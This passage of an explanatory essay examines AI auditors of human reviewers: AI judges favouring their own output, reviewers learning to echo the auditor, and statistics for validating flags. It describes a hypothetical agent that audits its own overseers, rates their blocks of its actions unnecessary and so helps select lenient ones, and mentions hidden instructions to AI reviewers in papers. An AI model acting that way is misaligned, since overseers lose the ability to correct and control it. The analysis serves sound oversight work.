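An ordinary quality check would have missed this. The workers who saw suggestions were no faster than the others, reported more confidence, and failed simple comprehension questions about as often. Because the task allows several plausible answers, the experiment can't show that their labels were worse. They were also labelling quotes rather than ruling on a colleague's disputed review, and a senior doctor might resist a suggestion better than they did. Still, an adjudicator who reads a flag sees an argument as well as a label,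 so there is little reason to expect the adjudicator to be unaffected.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what short texts reveal about their speakers, sensibly showed annotators the model's labels only after they had recorded their own. An expert then re-examined a set of items chosen with a focus on disagreement, and the expert's decisions became the reference standard. The model caught real omissions, such as an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" that people had failed to label as vegetarian. But choosing items for disagreement leaves out those where the annotators and the model made the same mistake, so these errors stay in the answer key and count in the model's favour.

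### Do AI judges favour AI work?

A biased answer key would be especially harmful if AI judges rated AI output too highly. An auditor with that bias would clear reviewers who approved bad output and flag those who rejected it.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defines *self-preference* as a model scoring its own output above other output that people consider equally good. According to a post of the same title about the study, all three models tested showed the strongest self-preference when a person had written the competing summary.

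A model may win often because its answers are better, so a count of wins is weak evidence of bias. Ansari and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model wrote them. They measure bias as the average rank the other seven models gave an answer, minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the other models ranked an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it third, the bias is one place.

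All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even the two Qwen models, whose answers usually came last, ranked their own work higher than the others did. Dropping the marking criteria made almost no difference, and naming each answer's author only lowered the bias from 1.24 to 1.15 places on a subset of 200 questions. The models were apparently responding to something in the text, such as style or the choice of evidence. Hiding authors' names is therefore a weak safeguard, though *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labelling a text as the judge's own work or someone else's can also bias the judge.

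The comparison group in this study also consisted of models, so a judge that ranked its own answer higher than the other models did may have been right. The doctors' review that could settle this is incomplete. An answer twice as long also ranked 1.31 places higher on average. Ansari and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which some AI judges gave long medical answers high scores even when the answers were written for unrelated questions. An AI auditor with this weakness could flag a doctor for cutting a long AI draft down to the two sentences the patient needed.

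The research group Epoch AI had models perform tasks that its staff regularly do, then graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard on any task, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. In an earlier round, described by Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart where a staff designer produced a clean one. If a model preferred the cluttered chart, it would be a poor auditor of the editor who rejected it.

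#### How general is the bias?

Evidence from other studies is more mixed. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models as judges on pairs of answers of roughly equal quality. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine were biased against them and three were close to neutral. More capable models were not reliably fairer. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, had three AI judges grade a set of models that included themselves, and found no strong pattern of self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes part of the bias in earlier studies to judges being unsure about hard items.

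Yang and colleagues' method is also circular, because two AI judges decided which answers were equally good. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale, yet the judges' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average. To check the method, the researchers had three human experts sort 1,000 answers into groups of similar quality. The researchers chose difficult pairs for this check, and the experts' groups matched the AI classification for 79.8% of them. This is reasonable support for the method, and it is independent of the AI judges.

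Self-preference may also weaken when there is a clear right answer. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) tested four models on writing tasks with instructions that a program can check. After the program confirmed that a draft broke an instruction and that a proposed edit fixed it, a model accepted or rejected the edit. The models showed little or no extra resistance to correcting their own drafts.

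An auditor's bias has to be measured for each model and task. The risk is greatest when quality is a matter of judgement and the auditor is the same model as the one under review.

### Training: approved labels shape the next auditor

If a company trains its next model only on labels the auditor approved, that model will learn the auditor's mistakes. If the company then builds its next auditor from that model, the new auditor may enforce those mistakes more strictly.

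Suppose 20% of raters prefer frank answers to cautious ones, and both preferences are defensible. An AI auditor wrongly throws out 30% of the frank raters' labels and none of the others, so frank raters' labels make up 15% of what remains. A second auditor trained on the remaining labels learns that the preference for frankness is rarer than it is. If the second auditor throws out half of the frank raters' labels in the next batch, their share falls to 11%, even though the raters haven't changed their minds. An accuracy test based on approved labels would show both auditors doing well, because the labels they wrongly threw out are not in the test.

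This whole cycle is a prediction, and the evidence covers only single steps. Hakimi and colleagues' classifiers made more of their errors with high confidence when models had supplied the training labels, which could make mistakes harder to find. But Song and colleagues' small gain from repairing human preference data suggests that one round of AI filtering can help. Some developers have replaced the human raters with a model, a method known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes that early studies found it did about as well as human feedback on benchmarks, or better. Training on AI judgements is evidently not always harmful, but developers risk losing the unfiltered human labels they would need to detect when it is.

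### Incentives: reviewers learn to agree

A reviewer who loses pay or standing when the AI auditor flags her has a reason to predict its verdict instead of forming her own. Suppose she and the auditor judge the same 100 outputs, and the auditor judges 90 correctly. She judges 78 of those 90 correctly, along with six of the ten that the auditor gets wrong. Her accuracy is 84%, and the auditor wrongly flags her on those six.

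If she learns to answer exactly as the auditor would, her accuracy rises to 90% and the auditor stops flagging her answers. The company's records show that she has improved, and on average she has. But because she no longer judges independently, nobody catches any of the auditor's ten errors, six of which she used to catch.

There is no direct evidence that reviewers adapt to an AI auditor in this way, but the nearest evidence makes it plausible. Workers in Schroeder and colleagues' study moved towards the models' answers with no reward for agreeing, and the doctors in the heart-sound experiment abandoned correct answers for a failing system's wrong ones. A financial reward for agreement would probably strengthen this tendency. It might also make some people check more carefully, if they expected the auditor to catch real mistakes, so the effect could differ between workplaces.

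### Authority: the overseen system influences its overseers

Suppose one model both writes code as an agent and audits the people who review its actions. A cautious reviewer blocks many of the actions, and the model, as auditor, rates most of these blocks unnecessary. The reviewer's manager moves her to other work, and the remaining reviewers approve more. The model has then helped choose its own overseers, though nobody gave it that power. The manager may have been right if the blocks really were unnecessary, but the model's opinion of its own actions is poor evidence that they were.

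Parts of this already happen. In the PrivacyAlign project, the auditor's flags influenced whose views on privacy counted, although the researchers decided whose work to remove. A system that gradually selects more lenient overseers for itself remains hypothetical.

The arrangement can also obscure who is responsible. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company claims to defer to its raters' independent judgement while steering the results. An AI auditor could make this easier, because the company could say that people had approved its model's behaviour without mentioning that it wrote the instructions for the auditor that helped choose those people.

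### When may an auditor call a human judgement wrong?

Where auditing people with AI becomes circular depends on why the company asked people. Coyne distinguishes three roles for the people who label training data. Under *extension*, they apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. Under *evidence*, they help establish something the designers want to know, which may be a fact or a community's view. Under *authority*, they have a right to help decide how the system behaves because they represent the people it affects. The table applies these roles to auditing, using Coyne's example questions.

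| Role of the raters | Example question | When could an auditor call a label wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | When the designers would have answered differently |
| Evidence about facts | Is this medication dosage correct? | When the facts contradict it |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | When it misreports those views, but not merely for being in the minority |
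| Authority | Should the chatbot take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? | Not for disagreeing, provided the answer is a reasonable reading of the question |

Who won in the last example is a matter of fact, but Coyne assigns the example to authority because the raters are deciding whether the chatbot should take a stance or decline, which is a question about legitimacy.

Golden questions and agreement checks suit only some of these roles. If raters are extending the designers' judgement, they can be tested against the designers' own answers. Coyne cites the 2022 InstructGPT project, in which OpenAI openly aimed to match its researchers' preferences and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. If raters are meant to represent a population, Coyne calls the same filter "self-defeat", because it removes the differences the company recruited them to provide.

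An AI auditor could change the raters' role without anyone deciding to. In a 2022 project, Anthropic let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement, though it banned a few for very poor work. If an auditor had flagged everyone who interpreted "harmless" differently than it did, the raters would have been extending the auditor's judgement, which is not one of Coyne's three roles.

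Coyne argues that a lone annotator has no special right to decide anything. The authority role would require a random or representative group, and the company's consent to be guided by it. Few pools of paid raters meet these conditions. Most are instead judging a fact, a community's view or the designers' preference, and many instructions don't make clear which. For example, a rater told only to judge whether an answer is "harmless" may reasonably wonder whose idea of harm to use.

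Coyne's main recommendation is to split a rating into its parts and judge each part by its own standard. If a rater compares two AI replies to a patient, an auditor could cite the guidance to dispute the rater's judgement of the dosage, but leave alone their choice of the warmer reply. The auditor could still flag a rater in any role for not reading the replies, because that is a claim about how the person worked. This includes a citizen on a representative panel, who is entitled to an unusual opinion but whose rating should not count if they haven't read the replies.

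### Could people and AI supervise each other?

If neither people nor AI systems deserve full trust, each could check the other. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) propose this for reviewing scientific papers in *Peer Review Demands AI–Human Mutual Supervision*. They argue that human reviewers are overloaded and sometimes have reason to harm rivals or help friends, while AI reviewers misread papers and invent claims.

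Their scheme has two separate phases. In one, an AI system writes a review without a score, and several people read it, score the paper and explain where they disagree with the review. In the other, people write reviews without scores, and the AI system infers a score from each review and flags any that seem superficial, unduly harsh or inaccurate. Each phase runs without access to the other's results, and nobody scores a review they wrote. The conference's senior editors see everything and make the decision. Disagreement between the phases is meant to show them which papers need attention.

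The researchers tried the scheme on one borderline paper that a machine learning conference had rejected. The four original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. ChatGPT 5.1 inferred scores of 6, 8, 6 and 8 from the same reviews, which raised the average from 5.75 to 7. It also flagged the review that had given the 3 as superficial, inaccurate and misguided. Four new people who scored the paper with the help of an AI review gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, and the editor still rejected it.

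We can't tell from one paper whether the flagged reviewer was careless or had found a serious flaw. But the example illustrates how an AI supervisor will often find strict reviewers too harsh, because AI reviewers tend to be more lenient than human ones. Wang, Spinde and colleagues reply that the leniency applies to every paper alike and that better prompts could correct it. That would work only if the model weren't more lenient towards some kinds of paper, such as those written in a style like its own, and setting the correction would require scores from people.

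The human supervision in this scheme may also be weaker than it looks. The people who supervise the AI review need not be experts and may only skim the paper, so the AI review could easily anchor their judgment. Two supervisors in the trial went back to the paper because they worried that the AI review was biased or lacked depth. This is encouraging, but they did it on their own initiative.

The researchers also acknowledge that authors can hide instructions to the AI in their papers, that reviewers may object to being judged by a machine, and that there is no agreed rule for what an editor should do when the two sides disagree. They recommend starting with the phase in which AI supervises people, because it requires the fewest changes. This is practical, but it leaves out the phase that makes the supervision mutual, so only the editors check the AI auditor until a conference adds that phase.

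### What breaks each circle?

Mutual supervision gives two fallible opinions, and both can be wrong. An outside anchor is a source of correction that doesn't depend on either.

| Anchor | Circles it can break | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Later outcomes, such as a cancer that appears after a clear scan | Measurement, training | Outcomes are slow or rare, or a rejected action never produces one |
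| Seeded errors | Measurement, incentives | The real errors differ from the planted ones |
| Executable tests, such as running the code | Measurement, training | Quality is a matter of judgement, or the test itself is wrong |
| Independent experts | All four, in part | They see the auditor's verdict first, or the auditor influences who they are |

The checks meant to prevent circularity can become circular themselves. If the auditor's own model writes the seeded errors, they will probably be ones it can recognise, so its measured sensitivity will be too high. If a model writes both the code and its tests, both may rest on the same misunderstanding. A person should therefore check a sample of the seeded errors and tests before anyone relies on them.

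To break the incentive circle, the planted errors should include some that the auditor is known to miss. A reviewer who has only learned to predict the auditor will miss them too, but one who still checks for herself will catch some. The company can reward her for those catches, which gives her a reason to disagree with the auditor when she has grounds.

The authority circle is the hardest to break, because tests and outcomes can establish who was right about a fact but not who should have a say. If a panel of citizens and an auditor disagree about whether a chatbot should discuss an election, no test can settle the disagreement. Protection has to come from rules under which people the auditor did not help select decide who may be removed, and can see the objections of the people the auditor flagged.

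## What validation would an AI auditor need?

Before anyone relies on an AI auditor, qualified people who haven't seen its flags need to judge a sample of the same reviews. Medical researchers have run studies like this for decades, because they have to check a new diagnostic test against something other than its own results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes statistical guidance for such studies, and much of it applies to AI auditors.

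### Defining a bad review

The study team should write down what counts as a bad review before it looks at any flags, because the result can depend on the definition. For example, none of the flags in the NHS chest-scan audit might have been confirmed under the Dutch hospitals' stricter rule for counting a miss.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists judged 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 scientific papers. They decided whether each criticism was correct, then whether a correct one mattered, and then whether one that mattered came with enough evidence. Researchers studying an AI auditor could copy this pattern by asking whether the reviewer accepted a real fault, whether the fault could do harm, and whether the reviewer had the time and information to find it. If the reviewer lacked the time or information, the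 way the job was set up is responsible for the miss.

These questions identify only mistaken reviews. Carelessness needs a separate definition, such as approving a document faster than anyone could read it, and the auditor's results on detecting it should be reported separately.

The definition also has to deal with items on which competent people disagree. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose giving the same instructions to two additional qualified people who did not help write the answer key. They designed the method for models that label texts on an ordered scale, and tested it on four tasks from education research. If people miss the key by one step on a share h of items and the model does so on a share m, the method attributes h/(h + m) of the model's one-step errors to the task. With h at 10% and m at 20%, that is a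 third. The formula is rough because it ignores whether people and the model made errors on the same items. But the human test takes little extra work, and an auditing team could use it to find out which of its "bad" reviews other experts would have written too.

A flag should count as correct only if it names the actual fault. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested models on long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, coding and other fields, where experts had identified the errors. It scored separately whether a model recognised that a solution was flawed and whether the model found the same error as the expert. One set of coding items consists of arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but misidentify what is wrong with it. An auditor that flags reviews for the wrong reasons may do well in a test but badly on later work.

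### Drawing the samples

Suppose an auditor reads 10,000 reviews and flags 670. The team draws 200 flagged and 300 unflagged reviews at random, shuffles them together and gives them to independent experts. The experts don't know which reviews the auditor flagged, who wrote them or how many bad ones to expect. They find 54 bad reviews among the 200 flagged ones and one among the 300 unflagged ones.

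| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| All reviews | 670 | 9,330 |
| Reviews the experts judged | 200 | 300 |
| Bad reviews they found | 54 | 1 |
| Implied number of bad reviews | 181 | 31 |
| 95% interval for that number | About 140 to 225 | About 1 to 170 |

Precision is 54 out of 200, or 27%, with an interval from about 21% to 34%. Specificity is 95%, and the interval is less than a percentage point wide because there are so many sound reviews. The best estimate of sensitivity is 181 out of 212, or 85%. But the auditor may have missed as few as one bad review or as many as 170, so its sensitivity could be anywhere from about 52% to over 99%. The range is this wide even though the experts have spent most of their time on unflagged reviews.

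Even if the experts found no bad reviews among the 300, the interval would run from zero to about 114 missed reviews, so sensitivity could be as low as 61%. If they instead judged 3,000 unflagged reviews and found ten bad ones, the interval for sensitivity would narrow to between about 76% and 92%.

That would take a lot of expert time. The scientists in Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study spent 469 hours on the 2,960 criticisms, or nine and a half minutes each. At that rate, the sample of 500 reviews would take about 80 hours and the larger sample over 500 hours.

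The team can get a more precise estimate from the same hours by sampling more heavily where it expects misses. It might check 200 of the 1,000 unflagged reviews that the auditor scored as most suspicious, and 100 of the other 8,330. Each bad review found in the suspicious group then counts as five in the estimate, and each one found in the rest counts as about 83. This works well if most misses are in the suspicious group, but even one miss among the other 100 would add about 83 to the estimate.

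#### When the experts are wrong

Experts also make mistakes, and a few mistakes can badly distort the estimate. If experts wrongly condemn 1% of sound reviews, they will add about three false misses to the 300 unflagged reviews. Together with the one real miss, these raise the estimated number of missed reviews from 31 to 124 and lower the estimated sensitivity from 85% to below 60%. Two experts should therefore judge every review separately, whether flagged or unflagged, and a third should settle their disagreements. The team should also publish how often the first two agreed. Kim, Yoon and colleagues describe two experiments in which a machine learning conference sent about a tenth of its submissions to two committees. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

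The FDA warns against discarding a test's unclear results, and suggests calculating the test's performance twice, counting those results first as positive and then as negative. If an AI auditor is allowed to answer "unsure" in unclear cases, the same method shows how much its measured performance depends on those answers.

### Checking only the flags

Most teams check only the cases the AI auditor flags. Similarly, doctors usually order a biopsy only after a suspicious test result, so they rarely learn which patients with normal results were ill. This distorts estimates of sensitivity and specificity, a problem called verification bias.

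It can distort the results even when the experts look at some unflagged cases. In the sample above, the experts found 55 bad reviews, 54 of them flagged, and 445 sound ones, 299 of them unflagged. Putting those numbers straight into the usual formulas gives a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 67%. Both are badly wrong, because the experts judged nearly a third of the flagged reviews but only 3% of the others. Scaling each group back up to its full size, as the table does, corrects this. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* credits an early version of this correction to Begg and Greenes.

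The precision estimate is still valid if the experts' cases were chosen only by the auditor's verdict. If a manager instead sends the experts the flags against people who have already drawn complaints, the precision estimate will also be too high, and reweighting flagged and unflagged cases will not correct it.

### Rechecking only the disagreements

Another popular shortcut, called discrepant analysis, is to compare a new test with an older, imperfect one, send only the disagreements to a better judge, and assume both tests are right wherever they agree. The FDA uses an example with 220 patients to show what is wrong with this method.

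The new test and the old one disagreed on nine patients. A reference standard showed that the new test was right about eight of them, and the table was revised to match. But both tests were wrong about seven of the 211 patients on whom they agreed.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| After rechecking only the nine disagreements | 97.8% | 100% |
| With the reference standard for all 220 patients | 86.3% | 99.4% |

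Revision can only turn disagreements into agreements, so apparent agreement cannot fall. The FDA points out that it would rise even if somebody settled the disagreements by tossing a coin.

*The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* (Hadgu, 1996) described the problem in studies of DNA tests for chlamydia and noted that the upward bias remains even if the final judge is perfect. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (Lipman and Astles, 1998) calculated its size. The bias usually makes the new test look better, and the share of abnormal specimens affects sensitivity and precision most when it is low. Bad reviews are usually rare, so this effect matters for auditors. The method was still in use later, in *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay for the simultaneous detection of Mycoplasma pneumoniae* and a second bacterium, where retesting the disputed samples raised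 the measured sensitivity for the second bacterium from 91% to 100% and specificity from 96% to 100%.

For an auditor, the two shortcuts are often the same, because a flag is usually a disagreement with the reviewer. A team that checks only flags should report that it doesn't know the auditor's sensitivity. If it counts every unflagged review as sound, the calculated sensitivity will be 100%, however many bad reviews the auditor missed. Nahum and colleagues made a similar assumption in their study of mislabelled texts, where they treated every label the models hadn't flagged as correct.

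### How many reviews are bad?

A company may care less about individual flags than about the overall rate of bad reviews, but the share of reviews flagged is a poor estimate of that rate. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) describes the same problem in disease screening and gives the correction.

Let θ be the true rate of bad reviews and p the share that the auditor flags. The flags consist of bad reviews it catches and sound ones it flags by mistake, so

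p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If an auditor with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 6.7% of reviews, the true rate of bad reviews is (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 2%. If it flags 9% the next month, the corrected rate is 4.7%, so the rate of bad reviews more than doubled while the flag rate rose by about a third.

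Errors in the two accuracy figures carry over into the corrected rate. If specificity is 96%, the first month's rate is 3.1%, and if it is 94%, the rate is 0.8%. At 93%, the formula gives a negative number. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both figures, and a way of dividing the expert labels that makes the interval narrower.

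That 2025 paper and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both apply the formula to AI judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives a method for teams that know only a range for their auditor's error rates. The method builds that range into the estimate and lets the error rates differ between kinds of item.

#### Combining a few expert labels with many machine labels

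Prediction-powered inference takes another route to the same number. The team starts with the auditor's rate on a large set, then uses a small random sample, which experts have also judged, to measure how far off the auditor is:

estimate = auditor's rate on the large set + (experts' rate − auditor's rate) on the small set.

Suppose the auditor flags 6.7% of the reviews in the large set. In a random sample of 500 other reviews, it flags 7.0%, but the experts find only 2.2% bad. The auditor's rate is therefore 4.8 percentage points too high in the sample, and subtracting that from 6.7% gives an estimate of 1.9%. This estimate is right on average, however bad the auditor is, because the subtraction removes the auditor's bias.

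It can still be a worse estimate than the experts' 2.2% alone. With 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity and 2% of reviews bad, the auditor's false flags add so much noise that the variance is about two and a half times as large. A refinement called PPI++ fixes this by giving the auditor only as much weight as it deserves:

estimate = experts' rate + λ × (auditor's rate on the large set − auditor's rate on the small set).

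In this example the best λ is about a quarter, which gives 2.1%. An auditor whose flags carry no information gets a weight of zero.

### How many expert labels can an auditor save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how much an AI judge can reduce the need for expert labels. The judge they considered marks a model's answers right or wrong. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones, the judge can multiply the effective number of expert labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), even if it marks an unlimited number of answers.

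The paper then assumes that the judge's marks are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are. Then ρ² can't exceed one half, so the multiplier can't exceed two. A company that needs 1,000 expert labels without the judge still needs at least 500 with it. This is because a judge that makes at least as many errors as the model adds a lot of noise compared with the few real mistakes it is meant to find.

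The theorem also applies to auditors, with reviewers in place of the model. In the running example, 98% of reviews are sound and the auditor judges 94.9% of all reviews correctly, so the limit applies. Here ρ² is only 0.23, so 500 expert labels plus any number of flags are as informative as about 650 expert labels alone. The limit would no longer apply if the auditor were wrong on fewer than 2% of reviews. Even an auditor that made half as many errors as the reviewers could at most quadruple the effective number of labels.

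In Dorner and colleagues' tests, on multiple-choice questions and comparisons of chatbot answers, the multiplier stayed below two, often well below, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no marks raised it a little. Those models are old, but the proof depends only on how good the judge is relative to the model it judges.

The proof assumes that experts label a uniformly random sample, but an auditor can save them more work by helping to choose the sample. With the running example's error rates, experts who judge 200 flagged and 300 unflagged reviews can estimate the rate of bad reviews about as precisely as if they had judged 1,850 chosen at random, because they spend less time on reviews that are almost certainly sound.

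### What if there is no reference standard?

When no expert can say which reviews were bad, the FDA recommends reporting how often two methods agree, separately for positive and negative results, and not calling the figures sensitivity and specificity. A single agreement rate is nearly useless when bad reviews are rare. If 2% of reviews are bad, an auditor that never flags anything is right 98% of the time.

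#### Latent class models

A latent class model, such as the Dawid-Skene method, treats the true status of each review as hidden and infers it from several judges' verdicts. Such models usually assume that the judges' errors are independent, and they can fail completely when judges make the same errors.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 reviews are bad. Two AI auditors built on the same AI model always give the same verdict, and they flag 60% of the bad reviews and 10% of the sound ones. A third, independent judge is much more accurate, and flags 90% of the bad reviews and 5% of the sound ones. A latent class model finds the hidden classes that best explain the verdicts, assuming that the judges' errors are independent. Two independent judges would agree every time only if neither made mistakes, so the latent class model wrongly estimates that the two AI auditors are perfect.

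| | True sensitivity | Estimated sensitivity | True specificity | Estimated specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each twin | 60% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Independent judge | 90% | 39% | 95% | 91% |

The best judge now looks like the worst, and the estimated rate of bad reviews is 15% instead of 10%. The model fits the verdicts perfectly, so a check of fit would not reveal the problem. Real auditors don't always agree, but errors they partly share push the estimates in the same direction.

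Statisticians can add terms for shared errors, but then they have to decide how much the errors can overlap. The FDA warns that different statistical models can fit the same data equally well and give very different accuracy figures. It recommends reporting results under a range of assumptions. For an AI auditor, the range of results might be too wide to be useful, and a few hundred expert judgements would probably help more than a more sophisticated statistical model.

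#### Later outcomes

An outcome such as a deleted database or a patient's return to hospital doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the review, but people see outcomes only for some decisions. The damage may show when a developer approves a dangerous command, but if she rejects a harmless one, nobody learns that it was harmless.

Suppose a team approves 900 commands and rejects 100, and 18 of the approved ones cause damage. The team can test whether its auditor would have flagged those 18 approvals, but not whether it is right to call a rejection needless, because the rejected commands never ran. An auditor tuned only on known damage would learn to favour reviewers who reject a lot. To test its judgments of rejections, the team could run a random sample of the rejected commands in an isolated copy of the system. A hospital can't send out a rejected medical reply to see what happens, so it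 would need experts to judge those replies.

Outcomes are also noisy evidence of how good any one review was. A patient may recover despite bad advice that a doctor approved, or get worse after good advice, and harm that nobody notices is counted as a success.

#### Seeded errors

Seeded errors give the team a reference standard for the items that contain them. The team should plant these errors in the AI output before the reviewers see it, then test the auditor on the ones the reviewers miss.

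Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones, as they were for the airport screeners. The mix of easy and hard errors matters as much as their style. Suppose an auditor catches 95% of obvious errors and 50% of subtle ones. If half the planted errors are obvious, its measured sensitivity is 72.5%. But if only a fifth of the errors that reviewers actually miss are obvious, it will catch 59% of them. The FDA calls this kind of mismatch spectrum bias and recommends including the full range of cases.

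Recchia and colleagues drew their flawed solutions from three sources. Experts wrote some, models produced others on request, and the rest were mistakes that models had made on questions selected for their difficulty. An auditor that scores well on all three sources is more likely to be reliable than one that scores well on only one. A team should still compare its seeded errors with the natural errors it finds in its random samples.

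### Testing groups separately, and testing again

An auditor can perform well on average but work badly for some people. The FDA recommends reporting results by site and by relevant subgroup. For an auditor, useful ways to divide the results include the reviewer's language and dialect, the kind of work and the difficulty of the item.

Suppose two groups of reviewers, native speakers and people who write their reasons in a second language, each get 2% of reviews wrong. The auditor catches 90% of the wrong reviews in both groups, but its specificity is 95% for native speakers and 90% for the second-language group. It will flag 6.7% of the native speakers' reviews and 11.6% of the second-language group's. If the company then applies the Rogan-Gladen formula with 95% specificity for everyone, the comparison will look rigorous but still be unfair, because the second-language group will appear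 to get 7.8% of reviews wrong, nearly four times the true rate.

Small samples won't show whether the auditor wrongly flags sound reviews more often in one group than in another. If it flags 5 of 100 sound reviews in one group and 10 of 100 in the other, the confidence intervals overlap heavily. The team needs about 430 sound reviews from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 5% and 10%. Checking many groups also produces spurious differences. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of AI judges, examined 22 subsets of its data without correcting for the number of comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of the 22 would stand out by chance. The study also found a result that reversed outside English, but measured it with only one family of judges.

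*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) develops methods for using machine labels to supplement a small sample of expert labels within each group. It also warns that one natural way to choose between estimates favours an estimate built directly from the expert labels, because it tests that estimate against the same labels.

#### When a model changes

An auditor's accuracy depends partly on the output that people are reviewing, so an old test of the auditor can become invalid when the model under review changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) to measure how well AI judges marked two models' answers to multiple-choice questions. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. It is also the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula,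 which corrects a measured rate for the judge's errors, so a small J magnifies any error in the correction.

On biology questions, Mistral Large, as judge, had a J of 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's. A second judge showed a similar gap. In one case, Fiedler corrected both models' scores with error rates measured on only one of them, and the wrong model came out as more accurate, with high confidence. The gap was smaller in mathematics, so a team can't assume how large it will be and has to measure J for each model.

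Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) call the general problem the "shelf life" of an AI judge. A team should repeat its test after any change to the model under review or to the auditor's model or instructions, and after a large change in the reviewers or their work. It doesn't need to repeat the whole study each time. Checking a modest random sample of flagged and unflagged reviews every month would show whether precision had dropped, although a fall in sensitivity would take longer to detect.

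### Different bars for items and people

An AI auditor doesn't need to be very accurate if it only flags reviews for a second look. If its precision is 27%, experts reread about four flagged reviews for every bad one they find, compared with 50 if they choose at random. If a missed error could injure someone, even 5% precision might be worthwhile.

An AI auditor needs much more validation before it is used to judge individual reviewers. Suppose it flags 12 of a reviewer's 100 reviews. If the auditor wrongly flags 5% of sound reviews, a reviewer who made no mistakes would get 12 or more flags only about 0.4% of the time. If it wrongly flags 10% of sound reviews in her line of work, that figure rises to about 30%. A company that hasn't measured the auditor's error rate on her kind of work can't tell which case applies.

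An auditor can even rank good reviewers in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues prove this for yes-or-no questions when everyone being judged is right wherever the judge is right. Suppose an auditor is right on 80 of 100 items. One reviewer is right on the same 80 and five more, and another is right on the same 80 and 15 more. If the auditor flags every disagreement, it wrongly flags the first reviewer five times and the second 15 times, so it ranks the more accurate reviewer lower.

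Before an auditor's flags count against anyone, experts should judge a random sample of that person's reviews, both flagged and unflagged, without knowing whose they are. The sample has to be large enough to distinguish the person from a typical colleague. In the airport study, it took hundreds of test images per screener to reach the reliability needed for decisions about individuals.

### What published auditors report

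Few published tests come close to this standard.

| System | Who or what checked unflagged work? | Reference standard |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT on "flawless" answers | Nobody, as a separate group | Raters who had read the critique |
| Dutch chest X-ray audit | Nobody | Hospital radiologists |
| Song and colleagues' audit of human preferences | A model, on a random sample | The same model |
| PrivacyAlign's audit of annotators | Researchers, mainly for people with many flags | The researchers' judgement |
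| Auto mode on dangerous commands | No need, as every command was dangerous | The planted command |
| Wang and colleagues' radiology proofreader | Two senior radiologists, on every report | The same radiologists, who hadn't seen the model's output |

The radiology proofreader has by far the best evidence, but it checked ordinary reports written by humans. None of the six gives sensitivity, specificity and precision for an audit of people who review AI output.

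Research on AI judges in general has similar gaps. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored only 15 of the 54 code samples. A model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39, so agreement with the labels is mostly agreement with that model, as the paper acknowledges. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* also acknowledges that no person audited any of its scoring decisions. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 104 papers on code review and found that many relied on poorly calibrated measures and that few ran the code to see who was right, though running code is often cheaper than asking an expert.

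## What should follow when an AI flags a reviewer?

A flag can lead to anything from a second look at one item to dismissal. The more a response would hurt a reviewer who did nothing wrong, the surer the employer has to be before choosing it.

| Response | Cost if the flag is wrong | What the employer needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Second review of the item | A few minutes of someone's time | Flags that beat random picks |
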